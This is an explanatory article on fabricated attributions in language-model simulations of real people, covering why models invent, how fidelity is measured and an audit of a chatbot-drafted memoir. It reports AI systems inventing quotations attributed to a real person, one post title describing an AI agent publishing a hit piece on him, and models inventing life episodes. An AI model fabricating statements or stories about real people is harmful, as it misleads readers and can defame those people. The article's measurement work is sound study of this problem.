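# Fabricated statements in language-model simulations of real people

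## What a simulated person is and when an attribution is fabricated

A simulation of a real person is a language model made to answer as a particular individual, living or dead. That individual is the simulated person, and the collected record of what they said, wrote or did is the source corpus. People have built or proposed such simulations to play historical figures, draft memoirs and guess how a known critic would receive an unpublished essay. In each of these uses, the model can produce sentences that sound like the person and appear among true details but never came from the person. Such a sentence, presented as the person's own, is a fabricated attribution. Deciding which sentences count as fabricated attributions takes some care because a simulation makes several kinds of claim and the record of any life has gaps.

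### How a language model comes to speak as someone

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where tokens are words or pieces of words. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives this example. After "Can you come", a model might give a high probability to "home" and a low one to "bananas", but after "Can you eat", the order reverses. To write, the software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

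The probabilities come from pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's numerical weights until it predicts a vast body of text well. Much of that text is by or about people. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that continuing a speech by Barack Obama or an argument on a forum requires some model of the people speaking. A model that has only been pretrained (a "base model") can therefore write as many different people. Developers usually train it further on dialogues so that it answers as a helpful assistant. Marks and colleagues favour the view that this post-training selects and refines one of the characters the model can already simulate, and leaves its ability to simulate others in place.

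A prompt is the text that a model receives before it starts to write. The prompt "Speak as Charles Darwin" works by changing which continuations are probable. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, compare the result to improvised theatre rather than an actor's performance of a part learned in advance. They use the example of twenty questions, in which a chatbot told to think of an object does not choose one unless it has somewhere to write the choice down. It generates answers consistent with its earlier ones, and if the player regenerates the final reveal, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well. A simulated childhood works in much the same way. Unless the name of a first schoolteacher is in the training text or the prompt, nothing determines it until the model writes it.

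A builder can give the model more knowledge of the person in three ways. The simplest is a longer prompt containing letters, interviews or even everything the person has published. The second is retrieval, in which a search finds the passages most relevant to each question and puts only those in the prompt. The third is fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights by training it further on the person's words. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2024), in *Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett.

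All three change the probabilities, but none turns the model into an index of the record. They may also change the model less than its in-character voice suggests. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play Darwin, Aristotle and other figures, and read the models' internal activity with a probe, a simple classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones. Fine-tuning the open model Llama 3.3 70B on 300 in-character exchanges made it answer identity questions as the character 98% of the time. Yet on a scale where false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1, the probe's readings for falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05. Prompting also changed what the models said with little internal change. So whatever internal signal of truth a model has seems to keep tracking the modern world while the model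 plays Darwin, which makes that signal a poor guide to what Darwin thought.

### Why prediction favours invention

Pretraining rewards probable continuations, so when a model completes a sentence spoken by a particular person, it produces what someone like that might plausibly say. Whether the person actually said it affects the output only to the extent that the training text or the prompt contains that information. Researchers at Anthropic reported in the company's Transformer Circuits Thread that they gave a model the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without its assistant formatting, and it continued with "pickleball". The model had no information about any Michael Batkin, but a sentence that begins this way nearly always ends with a sport.

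Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the point mathematically. They compare writing statements with the easier job of sorting plausible statements into valid and erroneous ones. A pretrained model can do the sorting, by accepting any statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is its error rate as a sorter, then the rate $\mathrm{err}$ at which it writes errors satisfies

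$$\mathrm{err} \geq 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid and the erroneous statements, and $\delta$ measures a kind of miscalibration that is normally small after pretraining. For birthdays $|V|/|E|$ is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. What remains is about twice the sorting error, and no sorter does well on facts that follow no pattern and that it has never met. One consequence is that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

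*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) makes an earlier version of this argument, but finds that pretraining gives no statistical reason to invent facts that tend to appear more than once in the training data. The argument therefore applies to a remark preserved in a single interview transcript, but not to a celebrity's often-repeated sayings. Both papers concern the recall of facts. They explain why a simulation can invent so much, but do not estimate how often it will.

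Instead of guessing, a model can abstain by declining to answer or by saying that the record does not show what the person thought. Post-training can teach this, though Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests of models discourage it, because they award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know". Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a "can't answer" signal is on by default and recognising a familiar name switches it off. With its assistant formatting restored, the model declined to name Michael Batkin's sport. But when a researcher asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous paper that he did not write. His name was familiar enough to weaken the signal, although the model lacked the answer. This failure is likely in simulations of public figures, because the model nearly always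 recognises their names. Another post in the Transformer Circuits Thread reports that role-playing a child strengthened the "I don't know" signal for a question that the model could answer.

In *Virtual Comments*, the essayist Gwern gives an example of a request that itself leads a model to fabricate. The proposal was to show writers on the forum LessWrong simulated comments on their drafts, under the names of well-known users, including Gwern. Readers there vote on comments, so the training data pairs each comment with a score, and the obvious way to get useful comments is to ask the model for high-scoring ones. High-scoring comments often contain strong evidence, such as citations or personal experience. If a draft suggests that some practice x might be helpful, the model may therefore write, as Gwern, "I've tried x over 100× and it never worked!" The comment would deserve its votes if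 Gwern had run a hundred trials, but Gwern almost certainly ran none, and nobody could have if x is a new idea.

On the real forum, a person runs trials, reports them, and then receives votes. A prompt that asks for a high score fixes the votes first, and the model then writes the sort of report that would have earned them, though no trials took place. Once written, the report's claims become part of the text from which the model predicts the next sentence, so further claims can build on them. Gwern made up this particular comment to illustrate a fault seen in real outputs from a base model, and rates chatbots as much better in this respect.

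### Five kinds of attributed statement

To quote someone verbatim is to claim that they used those exact words. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer on the Python library matplotlib, found invented quotations attributed to him in an article on the news site Ars Technica. One warned that AI agents can research individuals and publish personalised narratives about them at scale. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI tools, and had generated plausible quotations instead. The reporter said he had used ChatGPT while working ill and "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version", according to Harrison Dupré's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. A quotation is fabricated if the person did not produce those words, however well they sum up the person's view.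 The same test applies to simulations, although nobody had asked the chatbot to play Shambaugh in this case. Ars Technica's editor applied this rule in the retraction note, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*: "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said."

A paraphrase attributes only the content of a statement to someone, not the wording. Shambaugh does argue, in different words, that one person with a hundred agents could gather information, mix in false details and defame thousands of people, so the invented sentence would have been a tolerable paraphrase without its quotation marks. A paraphrase saying that Shambaugh demanded a ban on such agents would be fabricated, unless Shambaugh had made that demand somewhere.

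Attributing an opinion to a person means claiming that the person held it. A simulated Darwin that affirms natural selection states an opinion that Darwin published. If the same simulation approves of gene editing and a museum label reports this as Darwin's view, the opinion is fabricated.

A biographical attribution, such as a birthday or the authorship of a paper, is fabricated when the model has made up a date or credit that does not belong to the person. If the attribution is correct, it is not fabricated, regardless of how the model produced it.

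A remembered episode is a scene from the person's life, with a place, other people and something that happened. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (Renze, 2026) describes a chatbot-drafted book of first-person anecdotes about the author's own life. Many anecdotes put real employers and people into invented scenes. Others referred to children who do not exist, or to a car accident in adulthood that never happened. A remembered episode is fabricated if the scene did not happen, even when the office, the city and the colleague are all real.

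### Recorded and projected statements

Some of these claims are recorded statements, which are about what the person did say, think or do, and which a record can confirm. Others are projected statements, which are guesses at what the person would say on a matter that the record does not settle. Most of the simulated comments in Gwern's proposal would be projected statements. For example, the model would predict the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to a draft he has never seen. If the prediction is very good, it is reasonable to write "Yudkowsky would probably object that the sample is small." But "Yudkowsky objects that the sample is small" is a fabricated attribution because he has not made that objection, even if he would say exactly that on reading the draft.

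Writers usually mark this difference with words like "would" and "probably". A first-person simulation tends to lose it, because "I think the sample is small" has the same form whether it comes from an essay or from a guess. The sentence about the hundred trials of x is a claim that something happened, not a projection. A simulated Gwern who argued from general knowledge that x was unlikely to work would be projecting. Gwern would like simulated comments to stick to that kind of reasoning or to comments already published, but sees no obvious way to make a model do so.

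The accuracy of a projection has to be tested against evidence about the specific person being simulated. Argyle and colleagues found that GPT-3, when given the backgrounds of real survey respondents, reproduced patterns of opinion across American political groups, but they warned that this "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual".

### When the corpus contains nothing

A claim checked against the source corpus is supported if the corpus contains evidence for it, contradicted if the corpus conflicts with it, and unsupported if the corpus contains no evidence either way. Renze does not treat every unsupported claim as an invention, because an unverified scene "may be real-but-unrecorded", and uses the word "fabricated" only for scenes that the record contradicts. Most of what anyone says and does is never recorded. Even a claim that appears to contradict the record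 can be true. The audit had flagged some claims about Renze's education as false, but Renze then confirmed that they were true.

When a statement is missing from the corpus, the strength of the evidence against it depends on how likely the corpus would be to contain it if it were genuine. If a quotation is attributed to a particular blog post, reading the post settles the question. If a remark was supposedly made at a dinner thirty years ago, failing to find it is almost no evidence that it was fabricated. But a lack of evidence against a claim does not support it. If the builder knows that the model had no source for an anecdote, any match with the person's life would be luck, and the builder has no grounds for presenting the anecdote as the person's memory.

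### Hallucination in its two senses

A language model's inventions are usually called hallucinations, a word with two meanings. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) separates factuality hallucination, where the output is false about the world, from faithfulness hallucination, where it departs from a text the model was given. An output can be one kind without being the other. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that is given a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked for the address, the model answers that Holmes is fictional and has none, which is true of the world but unfaithful to the passage. They propose naming a reference world, meaning whatever counts as the truth for the purpose, before using the word. Each claim is then true, false or unknown in that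 world, and a hallucination is an output with at least one false claim. An invented memory that nobody can check is not a hallucination on this definition, because its truth is unknown. Researchers on summarisation have often been stricter and count anything the source does not support.

Evaluating a simulation requires checking both whether a statement is true and whether the person believed it. A simulated Aristotle who says that the Sun goes round the Earth is wrong about astronomy but faithful to Aristotle, as the builder intended. If he says that the Earth goes round the Sun, he is right about astronomy, but the simulation attributes to Aristotle a view he didn't hold. What Aristotle believed is also a fact about the world, so a reader who takes the second answer as his opinion forms a false belief about history.

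Attributions are harder to judge when the person's own words conflict with other evidence. If someone misdated a wedding in a letter, a simulation that repeats the date matches the letter but is wrong about the wedding. Liu and colleagues ask for a stated conflict policy, a rule for which source to follow. Under the memoir audit's policy, Renze's written confirmation of a point overrode every other source. A dead person can't give such confirmation, so whoever checks the simulation has to decide beforehand which documents take precedence.

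## Measuring how far a simulation keeps to the source corpus

Once the checker has decided which documents take precedence, they can measure fidelity. They build the corpus, confirm who spoke and when, set some material aside, write questions, split the simulation's answers into single claims, label each claim supported, unsupported or contradicted, and report the rates with their margins of error. The early steps need the most care because a faulty corpus still produces percentages that look precise.

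### Building the corpus

The source corpus has to be independent of the simulation. If it includes text that a language model wrote about the person, such as a summary or one of the simulation's earlier answers, later checks will mark any invention in that text as supported. Journalism can also introduce invented statements. Ars Technica retracted an article that attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, and anyone who collected his press quotations before the retraction would have recorded them as his own words.

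For *InterviewSim*, Li, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) built a corpus for 1,000 public figures from recorded interviews. GPT-4.1 first screened out panel discussions, scripted monologues and recordings in which the person was the host. Trained annotators then reviewed about 32,000 records and kept 73.5%. They rejected the others for problems such as the wrong person, several guests at once or unintelligible audio.

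In a recording with many voices, the checker also has to know who said each sentence. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) worked from public Zoom meetings, where the software highlights the speaker's video tile. They read the name off that tile once per second and matched it to the transcript. Crowd workers who compared utterances with a list of speakers picked the right speaker 98.5% of the time. Even a few errors matter, because the checker will treat a misassigned sentence as proof that the wrong person said it.

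Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 turn each transcript into question-and-answer pairs, removing hesitations and repairing broken sentences. The pairs are good enough for checking content, but checking quotations requires the raw transcript, because the repaired sentences are no longer exactly what the person said.

### Holding material back

If a simulation was given the test answers, a good score shows only that it can repeat them. For each person, Li and colleagues gave the simulation the oldest 80% of the transcripts and kept the newest 20% for testing. A random split would be a weaker test, because someone promoting a book tells the same story in ten interviews in a month, and copies of it would end up in both sets.

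Held-out material is also the best evidence on projected statements, because the simulation's guess can be compared with the person's real answer. However, a split by date penalises a simulation when the person has changed their mind since the earlier interviews. InterviewSim instructed its judge (the model that labels the answers) to be lenient about this because "Opinions can evolve over time". A stricter approach is to state the year in which the simulation is meant to be speaking, and to decide before the test which later changes of view count as errors.

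### Writing the questions

The questions in InterviewSim come from real interviews, so each one has a real answer. Testing a simulation also requires questions that the corpus cannot answer, because those are the most likely to draw out fabrications. Some can ask for plausible private details, such as the name of a first schoolteacher. Others can ask about events after the last document, or rest on a false premise, such as why the person left a job they never held. Before using such a question, evaluators should search the corpus to confirm that the answer is missing. When asked one, the simulation should abstain, correct the premise, or give a guess and mark it as one.

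Multiple-choice questions can't measure how far a simulation keeps to its source corpus. In InterviewSim's multiple-choice test, the model had to pick an option and could not refuse. Given only the person's name, GPT-4.1 chose correctly 85.9% of the time. That score is fairly good for recognising facts about famous people, but it doesn't measure what the model would make up if it had to write the answer itself.

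The mix of questions also changes the score. Li and colleagues found that roughly 16% to 23% of answers about social identity (such as age, education and family background) contradicted known facts, depending on how they built the simulation. For questions about motivations and values, the figure was below 3.5%. A builder could therefore get a much better overall score just by asking more about values, which is a good reason to report the results for each kind of question separately.

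### Matching quotations

An evaluator can check words in quotation marks by searching for them in the source corpus. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) counts a string as quoted only if it appears verbatim in the corpus. It makes sense to standardise capitals, spacing and punctuation in both texts before searching, or a real quotation will look fabricated when one text uses curly apostrophes and the other uses straight ones.

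Weller, Marone and colleagues (2023), in *According to*, offer a measure for partial matches, the QUIP-Score. It slides a window of 25 characters, about five words, along the generated text $Y$ and looks up each window in the corpus $C$:

$$\mathrm{QUIP}(Y;C)=\frac{\text{number of 25-character windows of } Y \text{ found in } C}{\text{number of 25-character windows in } Y}$$

With Wikipedia as the corpus, Wikipedia pages scored 99.9% and documents from a general collection of training text averaged 17%, so unrelated writing still scores above zero. The team also read 200 model answers to general-knowledge questions, 50 from each quarter of the scale, and judged 20% of the answers in the lowest quarter to be hallucinations, compared with 6% in the highest.

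The QUIP-Score falls for an honest paraphrase, which uses other words, and stays high for some serious misquotations. Suppose a simulation reproduces a 200-character passage but drops the word "not" from the middle. Only 23 of the text's 176 overlapping 25-character windows cross the gap, so it still scores about 87% even though it reverses the person's meaning. Text presented as a quotation should therefore have to match in full. Even an exact quotation can mislead if the person was summarising an opponent's view. The QUIP-Score is useful for finding near matches that a human should then read in context.

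### Checking claim by claim

Most of what a simulation produces is paraphrase, opinion and anecdote, which no string search can settle. The usual method for such text comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They break an answer into "atomic facts", short sentences that each carry one piece of information, and check every one against a chosen source. The score for an answer $y$ with the list of facts $A_y$ is

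$$f(y)=\frac{\text{number of facts in } A_y \text{ that the source supports}}{|A_y|},$$

averaged over all the prompts that the model did not decline. Sentences are too large a unit, since 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. The position of a claim matters as well. In every model they tested, precision was lower towards the end of the text, so a checker who samples only opening sentences will get a flattering result.

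Min and colleagues tested their method by asking models for short biographies and checking them against Wikipedia. This tested factual recall, so their percentages for 2023 models don't apply to simulations, but the method can be adapted. It assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, keeps these assumptions. A person's letters and interviews often violate the first and third assumptions, so the checker needs a conflict policy.

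A larger change is to count a simulation's unsupported and contradicted claims separately. FActScore labels both "Not-supported", whether the source conflicts with the claim or doesn't mention it. When the team examined 30 such claims from one system, they found that individual sentences on Wikipedia contradicted 13 of them. Another seven were errors because the page would have mentioned the fact if it were true, such as an actress's role in a well-known film. With a box of letters, a reader can rarely infer that a claim is false from the fact that the letters don't mention it.

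FActScore also measures only precision. A simulation that repeats three safe facts, or declines to answer nearly every question, can score 100%. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside the score. For a simulation, it also helps to report the abstention rate separately for questions that can be answered from the corpus and those that can't.

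For example, the builder asks a simulation of Clara Venn, an imaginary botanist, how she came to study mosses. The answer contains eight claims.

| Claim in the simulated answer | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Venn grew up in Leeds | supported |
| Venn's father was a pharmacist | supported |
| The father gave Venn a hand lens at the age of seven | unsupported |
| Venn studied botany at Glasgow | supported |
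| A lecturer there said nobody would pay Venn to look at moss | unsupported |
| Venn's first fieldwork was on Skye | unsupported |
| It rained on every day of that trip | unsupported |
| Venn's first paper appeared in 1981 (the corpus has 1984) | contradicted |

One of the eight claims contradicts the record, a contradiction share of 12.5%. The record neither supports nor contradicts four others, so five of the eight, or 62.5%, lack support. The builder has no grounds for presenting these five as facts about Venn's life, and they include nearly everything that makes the answer vivid. The 62.5% is not an estimate of how much the model made up, because some of the four might be true but unrecorded.

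### Why a contradiction ratio can hide most invention

The contradiction ratio in InterviewSim counts whole answers. An AI judge compares each answer with a summary of facts about the person and labels it Entailment (the facts support it), Neutral or Contradiction. With $R$ as the set of all answers,

$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{\text{number of answers in } R \text{ labelled Contradiction}}{|R|}.$$

Venn's answer would count as one contradiction because of the date. If the builder corrected 1981 to 1984, the answer would no longer count, although half of its claims would still be unsupported. The judge's instructions also exclude missing information from contradictions and include the line "If uncertain, prefer Neutral". These rules are sensible for a measure of contradiction, and Li and colleagues do not present it as a measure of fabrication. But a reader who sees a ratio of 6% may well conclude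 that the other 94% of answers are free of fabrication.

A claim can only contradict a record that covers the same point. Suppose a simulation makes 100 false statements about a life, spread evenly over topics, and the corpus covers a tenth of those topics. A perfect checker would find about 10 contradictions, or about 50 if the corpus covered half the topics. All else being equal, a thinner record gives a lower contradiction ratio, but other differences can outweigh this effect. With a name-only prompt, InterviewSim's ratio was higher for the full 1,000 people (9.0%) than for 100 people with plentiful interviews (7.1%), presumably because the model knew less about the others.

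The ratio is still worth reporting, since a contradiction is the strongest evidence of error a corpus can provide. But the ratio must be reported alongside the share of unsupported statements.

### The Active-Passive-Constraint score

Both FActScore and the contradiction ratio check only what the simulation said, so neither detects a relevant fact that it left out. Peng and Shang (2024), in *Quantifying and Optimizing Global Faithfulness in Persona-driven Role-playing*, start from the record instead. They split it into statements, each with one fact about the character, and compare every statement with every answer. A statement relevant to the question is an active constraint, meaning that the answer should follow from it, while an irrelevant statement is a passive constraint, which the answer only has to avoid contradicting.

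Small classifiers estimate three probabilities for each statement $s$: that it is relevant to the question ($g_s$), that it entails the answer ($e_s$), and that it contradicts the answer ($k_s$). The Active-Passive-Constraint (APC) score is the expected number of satisfied constraints:

$$\mathrm{APC}=\sum_{s}\big[\,g_s e_s+(1-g_s)(1-k_s)\,\big].$$

Most statements are irrelevant to any given question, so even an empty answer satisfies most of the list. Peng and Shang therefore subtract what a permanently neutral answer would earn, $\sum_s(1-g_s)$. The algebra then simplifies to

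$$\Delta\mathrm{APC}=\sum_{s}\big[\,g_s e_s-(1-g_s)k_s\,\big].$$

An answer gains a point for each relevant statement it reflects and loses one for each irrelevant statement it contradicts. On three invented characters, this score ranked seven role-playing methods almost exactly as human raters did, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.99 when GPT-4 made the judgements. When GPT-4 instead gave a single overall mark, the correlations were 0.81 to 0.92, and the marking got worse as the list of statements grew. According to Peng and Shang, GPT-4 tended to give a high mark to any answer that contained some correct information.

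The simplified formula also shows a weakness for measuring fabrication. If a statement is certainly relevant, so that $g_s=1$, only $e_s$ is left. When asked where Venn grew up, a simulation that answers "Paris" and one that answers "I don't know" both score zero on the Leeds statement, so the score on that statement doesn't distinguish fabrication from abstention.

The score is also unreliable for invented details outside the list. An imaginary trip to Skye contradicts no statement on the list, so it loses no points on the passive side. Strictly, an answer with an extra detail no longer follows from any statement, which should lower $e_s$. The size of the drop depends on the classifier, because Peng and Shang describe the active condition more loosely, as incorporating the statement's content. The totals also depend on the length of the list, so they can't be compared between people. For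 these reasons, the score works better for comparing versions of one simulation than for certifying that any of them is honest.

### Measures of resemblance

Several common scores measure how much a simulation sounds like the person. Papers often call this "persona fidelity", which can confuse readers who take fidelity to mean agreement with the record. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explicitly separates persona fidelity, which concerns psychological and stylistic traits, from factual consistency.

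Perplexity measures how well a model predicts sentences the person wrote or spoke. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. It is calculated only on those real sentences, not on the simulation's own output, so a model can have very low perplexity on someone's speeches and still invent a speech when it generates text.

The classifier fool rate is calculated from generated text. Merrill and Srivastava train a classifier for each speaker to tell that speaker's utterances from everyone else's, then count how many simulated utterances it accepts. A companion measure, speaker attribution accuracy, is how often a classifier picks the intended speaker from the whole group. A fabricated statement can score well on both measures if it matches the speaker's vocabulary and concerns. In one of their simulated hearings, judges of the District of Columbia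 Court of Appeals, under their real names, question an appellant about an interrogation behind a locked door. The exchange follows courtroom procedure closely, which would raise its fool rate even though the judges never spoke the lines.

Personality scores are further still from the facts. In InterviewSim, a judge rates the simulation and the real person as low, neutral or high on each of the Big Five traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). With the levels numbered 1 to 3, the alignment is

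$$1-\frac{\sum_{\text{traits}}|\text{real level}-\text{simulated level}|}{10}.$$

A profile that is neutral on every trait is at most one step off on each, so it scores at least 50% for anybody. Two sets of interviews with the same real person agreed by 89.4% on average. The useful range between these figures is therefore narrow, and the score does not depend on whether an anecdote happened.

Models can imitate parts of a person's style better than they recall facts about that person. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) scored six abilities separately and found that models did best on vocabulary and consistency of opinion, and worst on tone and on recalling the person's history.

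### When the judge is a model

Checking claims by hand is slow. In the FActScore study, each biography contained 26 to 41 facts and cost about $4 to check. Most evaluations therefore use a language model as the judge, so the judge's mistakes affect the results.

A judge without access to the source can be badly wrong. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT check InstructGPT's biographies from memory, it estimated that 82.1% of the facts were supported, while human checkers found 42.5%. Giving it passages from Wikipedia lowered its estimate to 47.6%, which was still too high. Most of its remaining errors were unsupported facts that it had marked as supported, a serious bias when the purpose is to find fabrications. Another judge they tested came closer to the human figure because its errors in the two directions cancelled out, but it was less accurate on individual facts. Such a judge can be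 used to estimate the overall rate of support, but it shouldn't be used to decide which sentences to delete.

To check the contradiction labels in InterviewSim, two annotators reviewed 300 of the judge's decisions, and a third person settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with the settled labels on whether there was a contradiction 88.3% of the time, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.734. Both figures are respectable, but they may be inflated because the annotators could see the judge's label and explanation while deciding. If the judge and the annotators used the contradiction label about equally often, these figures imply that about a third of the 300 items were contradictions. The share was far lower in the main experiment, so the judge's accuracy on this sample can't be assumed to hold there.

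The disagreement between judges is more worrying. Li and colleagues gave three judges the same instructions and the same answers. For the name-only prompt, GPT-4o flagged contradictions in 7.1% of answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 19.9%, and at most one of these figures can be right. A contradiction ratio therefore means very little without the name of the judge, though comparisons between methods were more consistent across judges.

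It is possible to correct for a judge's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses a calibration set, a sample that both humans and the judge have labelled. For a judge that looks for claims lacking support, sensitivity $q_1$ is the share of truly unsupported or contradicted claims that it flags, and specificity $q_0$ is the share of supported claims that it leaves alone. If $\theta$ is the true share lacking support, the judge will flag a share

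$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

The following numbers are hypothetical. A judge flags 300 of 1,000 claims, so $p=0.30$. In the calibration set it caught 60 of 100 claims that lacked support and wrongly flagged 5 of 100 that were supported, which gives $q_1=0.60$ and $q_0=0.95$. The corrected share is

$$\theta=\frac{0.30+0.95-1}{0.95+0.60-1}=\frac{0.25}{0.55}\approx 45\%.$$

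The uncorrected figure would have understated the problem by about a third, and its margin of error would have been too narrow. The 95% interval around 30% runs from about 27% to 33% if it accounts only for uncertainty from the sample of 1,000 claims. The corrected interval must also include the uncertainty in the two calibration samples, and it runs from roughly 35% to 56%. The same judge couldn't measure a rate so low that it flagged just 4% of claims. Its false alarms alone should come to 5%, so the formula would give a negative number.

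The correction depends on the judge making the same kinds of error in the test as in the calibration set. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against sharing one calibration among several models without justification, and notes that when models score closely, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead. In the FActScore results, the ChatGPT judge's bias varied by model. When given passages from Wikipedia, it overrated InstructGPT by about five percentage points, ChatGPT by seven and the search-based PerplexityAI by less than one. A builder comparing a prompted simulation with a fine-tuned one should therefore label a sample from each.

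Unsupported claims also tend to cluster within an answer, since a simulation that invents a trip may also invent the weather and the companions. A confidence interval that treats claims as independent will therefore be too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole answers when computing the interval. Li and colleagues ran their significance tests over 100 people rather than over 30,355 answers for a similar reason.

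### What zero failures in 60 answers establishes

If a test finds no fabricated attributions in 60 of a simulation's answers, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate per answer is below about 4.9%. When the true rate is $r$, the chance of 60 clean answers in a row is $(1-r)^{60}$, which is 55% at a failure rate of 1%, 30% at 2%, and 5% at about 4.9%. A public simulation that gives 10,000 answers could therefore produce over 400 fabrications and still be consistent with the test result. Lowering the upper limit to 1% takes about 300 clean answers.

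The 4.9% limit assumes that the 60 questions resemble the ones users will ask, that the answers are independent, and that the checker catches every fabrication. If the checker catches only 80% of them, the limit rises to 6.1%. Sixty polite biographical questions also don't show how often the simulation would fabricate if a user spent an hour pressing it for childhood memories.

### When the model has already read the held-out interviews

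Material held out of the prompt may still have been in the model's pretraining data. If a published interview from 2022 was included, the simulation can reproduce the person's real answers from memory, and the score will then overstate how well it would do on a question the person had never discussed in public. Memorization is less of a problem in the finished product, where a correctly recalled statement is accurate whatever its source. It becomes a problem when the builder treats the test score as evidence of how accurate projected statements, or simulations of less famous people, will be.

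Li and colleagues checked for memorisation by dividing their questions at June 1, 2024, when GPT-4.1's training data ended. About 27,600 of the 30,355 questions came from later interviews, which the model cannot have memorised. On these, supplying relevant passages still brought the answers closer to the real ones than a name-only prompt did, so memorisation cannot explain the whole benefit. The effect on contradictions was less robust, and it disappeared when GPT-4o was the judge. Later interviews also repeat earlier material. The gain in similarity was about three times as large for the questions most like earlier ones as for the most novel quarter, which suggests that a good part of the test measures retrieval of stories the person has told before.

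Peng and Shang invented their three test characters so that no model could have read about them. This tests whether a method keeps to the statements it receives, but not whether it still does so when the model already has associations with a famous name. For a real person, the cleanest test material is unpublished letters or interviews given after the model's cutoff, and the builder needs new material with each move to a newer model. It also helps to run every test once with only the person's name in the prompt, because whatever the model gets right in that run did not come from the corpus.

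## A worked audit: 366 days of a machine-written autobiography

Renze's audit, published in August 2026, covers a chatbot-drafted memoir that is close to a book-length name-only run. The models that wrote it had a few facts about Heather Renze's life but none of the corpus. Auditors then checked every day of the memoir against her records. The audit is the most direct evidence available on how often models invent remembered episodes, although its headline figure is easy to misread.

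### The book and the record

The book has a page for each day of a leap year, built around a quotation and a first-person anecdote. In July 2025 Renze used OpenAI's o3-pro to design a template for the entries. Three other OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini-high) wrote entries from it in chat, and the coding tool Cursor ran a one-shot version of the same prompt. The surviving logs don't record which model wrote each day. The documented inputs were the template, two example days containing some personal facts, and the day's quotation. Renze also kept a curated knowledge base for a professional "digital twin", but never gave it to these models.

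The independent record included 19 memoir chapters, a ledger of anecdotes and the text of Renze's published book, *Birth of a Unicorn*. In July 2026, agents based on Anthropic's Claude compared each day's central scene with this record, gave the scene one of four verdicts and noted the evidence. Renze ruled on only four critical points.

| Verdict | Meaning | Days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | the record corroborates the scene | 12 | 3.3% |
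| Weak | real setting or person, invented scene | 227 | 62.0% |
| Unverified | nothing in the record to anchor the scene | 108 | 29.5% |
| Contradicted | the record conflicts with the scene | 19 | 5.2% |

"Weak" and "unverified" claims are both unsupported. The rubric describes weak scenes as "invented", but the auditors could establish only that the record did not contain them.

### What 96.7% measures

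The last three rows total 354 of the 366 days, or 96.7%, with a 95% interval from 94.4% to 98.1%. Renze calls this the verification-failure rate, meaning the share of days for which the auditors found no corroboration. Only the 19 contradicted days are proven false, so if every label is right, the share of false scenes could be anywhere from 5.2% to 96.7%.

The true figure is probably much nearer the top of that range, because the models had no source for most of what they wrote and could match Renze's life only by luck. The record was enough to confirm or contradict the model's account on 31 days, and it contradicted 19 of them. Renze argues that these contradictions make it unsafe to read the unsupported days as "probably fine", which seems right. But the 19-in-31 proportion can't be applied to the other 335 days, because one wrong detail is enough to contradict a scene, while verifying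 it requires the scene itself to be in the record. A few repeated errors also account for most of the contradictions.

### False premises and true scenes

The audit used keywords to track nine premises it had flagged as false (Renze later confirmed one of them). Of the 19 contradicted days, 15 matched at least one premise. Several of the premises distort something true. Renze lived in an RV at Disney World, and the book describes an RV trip to Disney "with the kids", who do not exist. She lived on a sailboat in Mexico, and the book says she is preparing to sail to New Zealand. She survived a car accident as a teenager, and in the book she is in a hospital bed after another accident as an adult. The book also describes medical treatment she never had.

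The same falsehoods turn up months apart, and Renze compares them to attractors that the models kept falling into. A simpler explanation may be that earlier entries were still in the chat when a model wrote later ones, so it treated the children as established. Too little of the original prompting survives to test this. The book is also inconsistent despite the repetition. In February, Renze nervously applies to an event called AntarctiConf, and in October a "co-organizer" finds her at two in the morning on the night before it.

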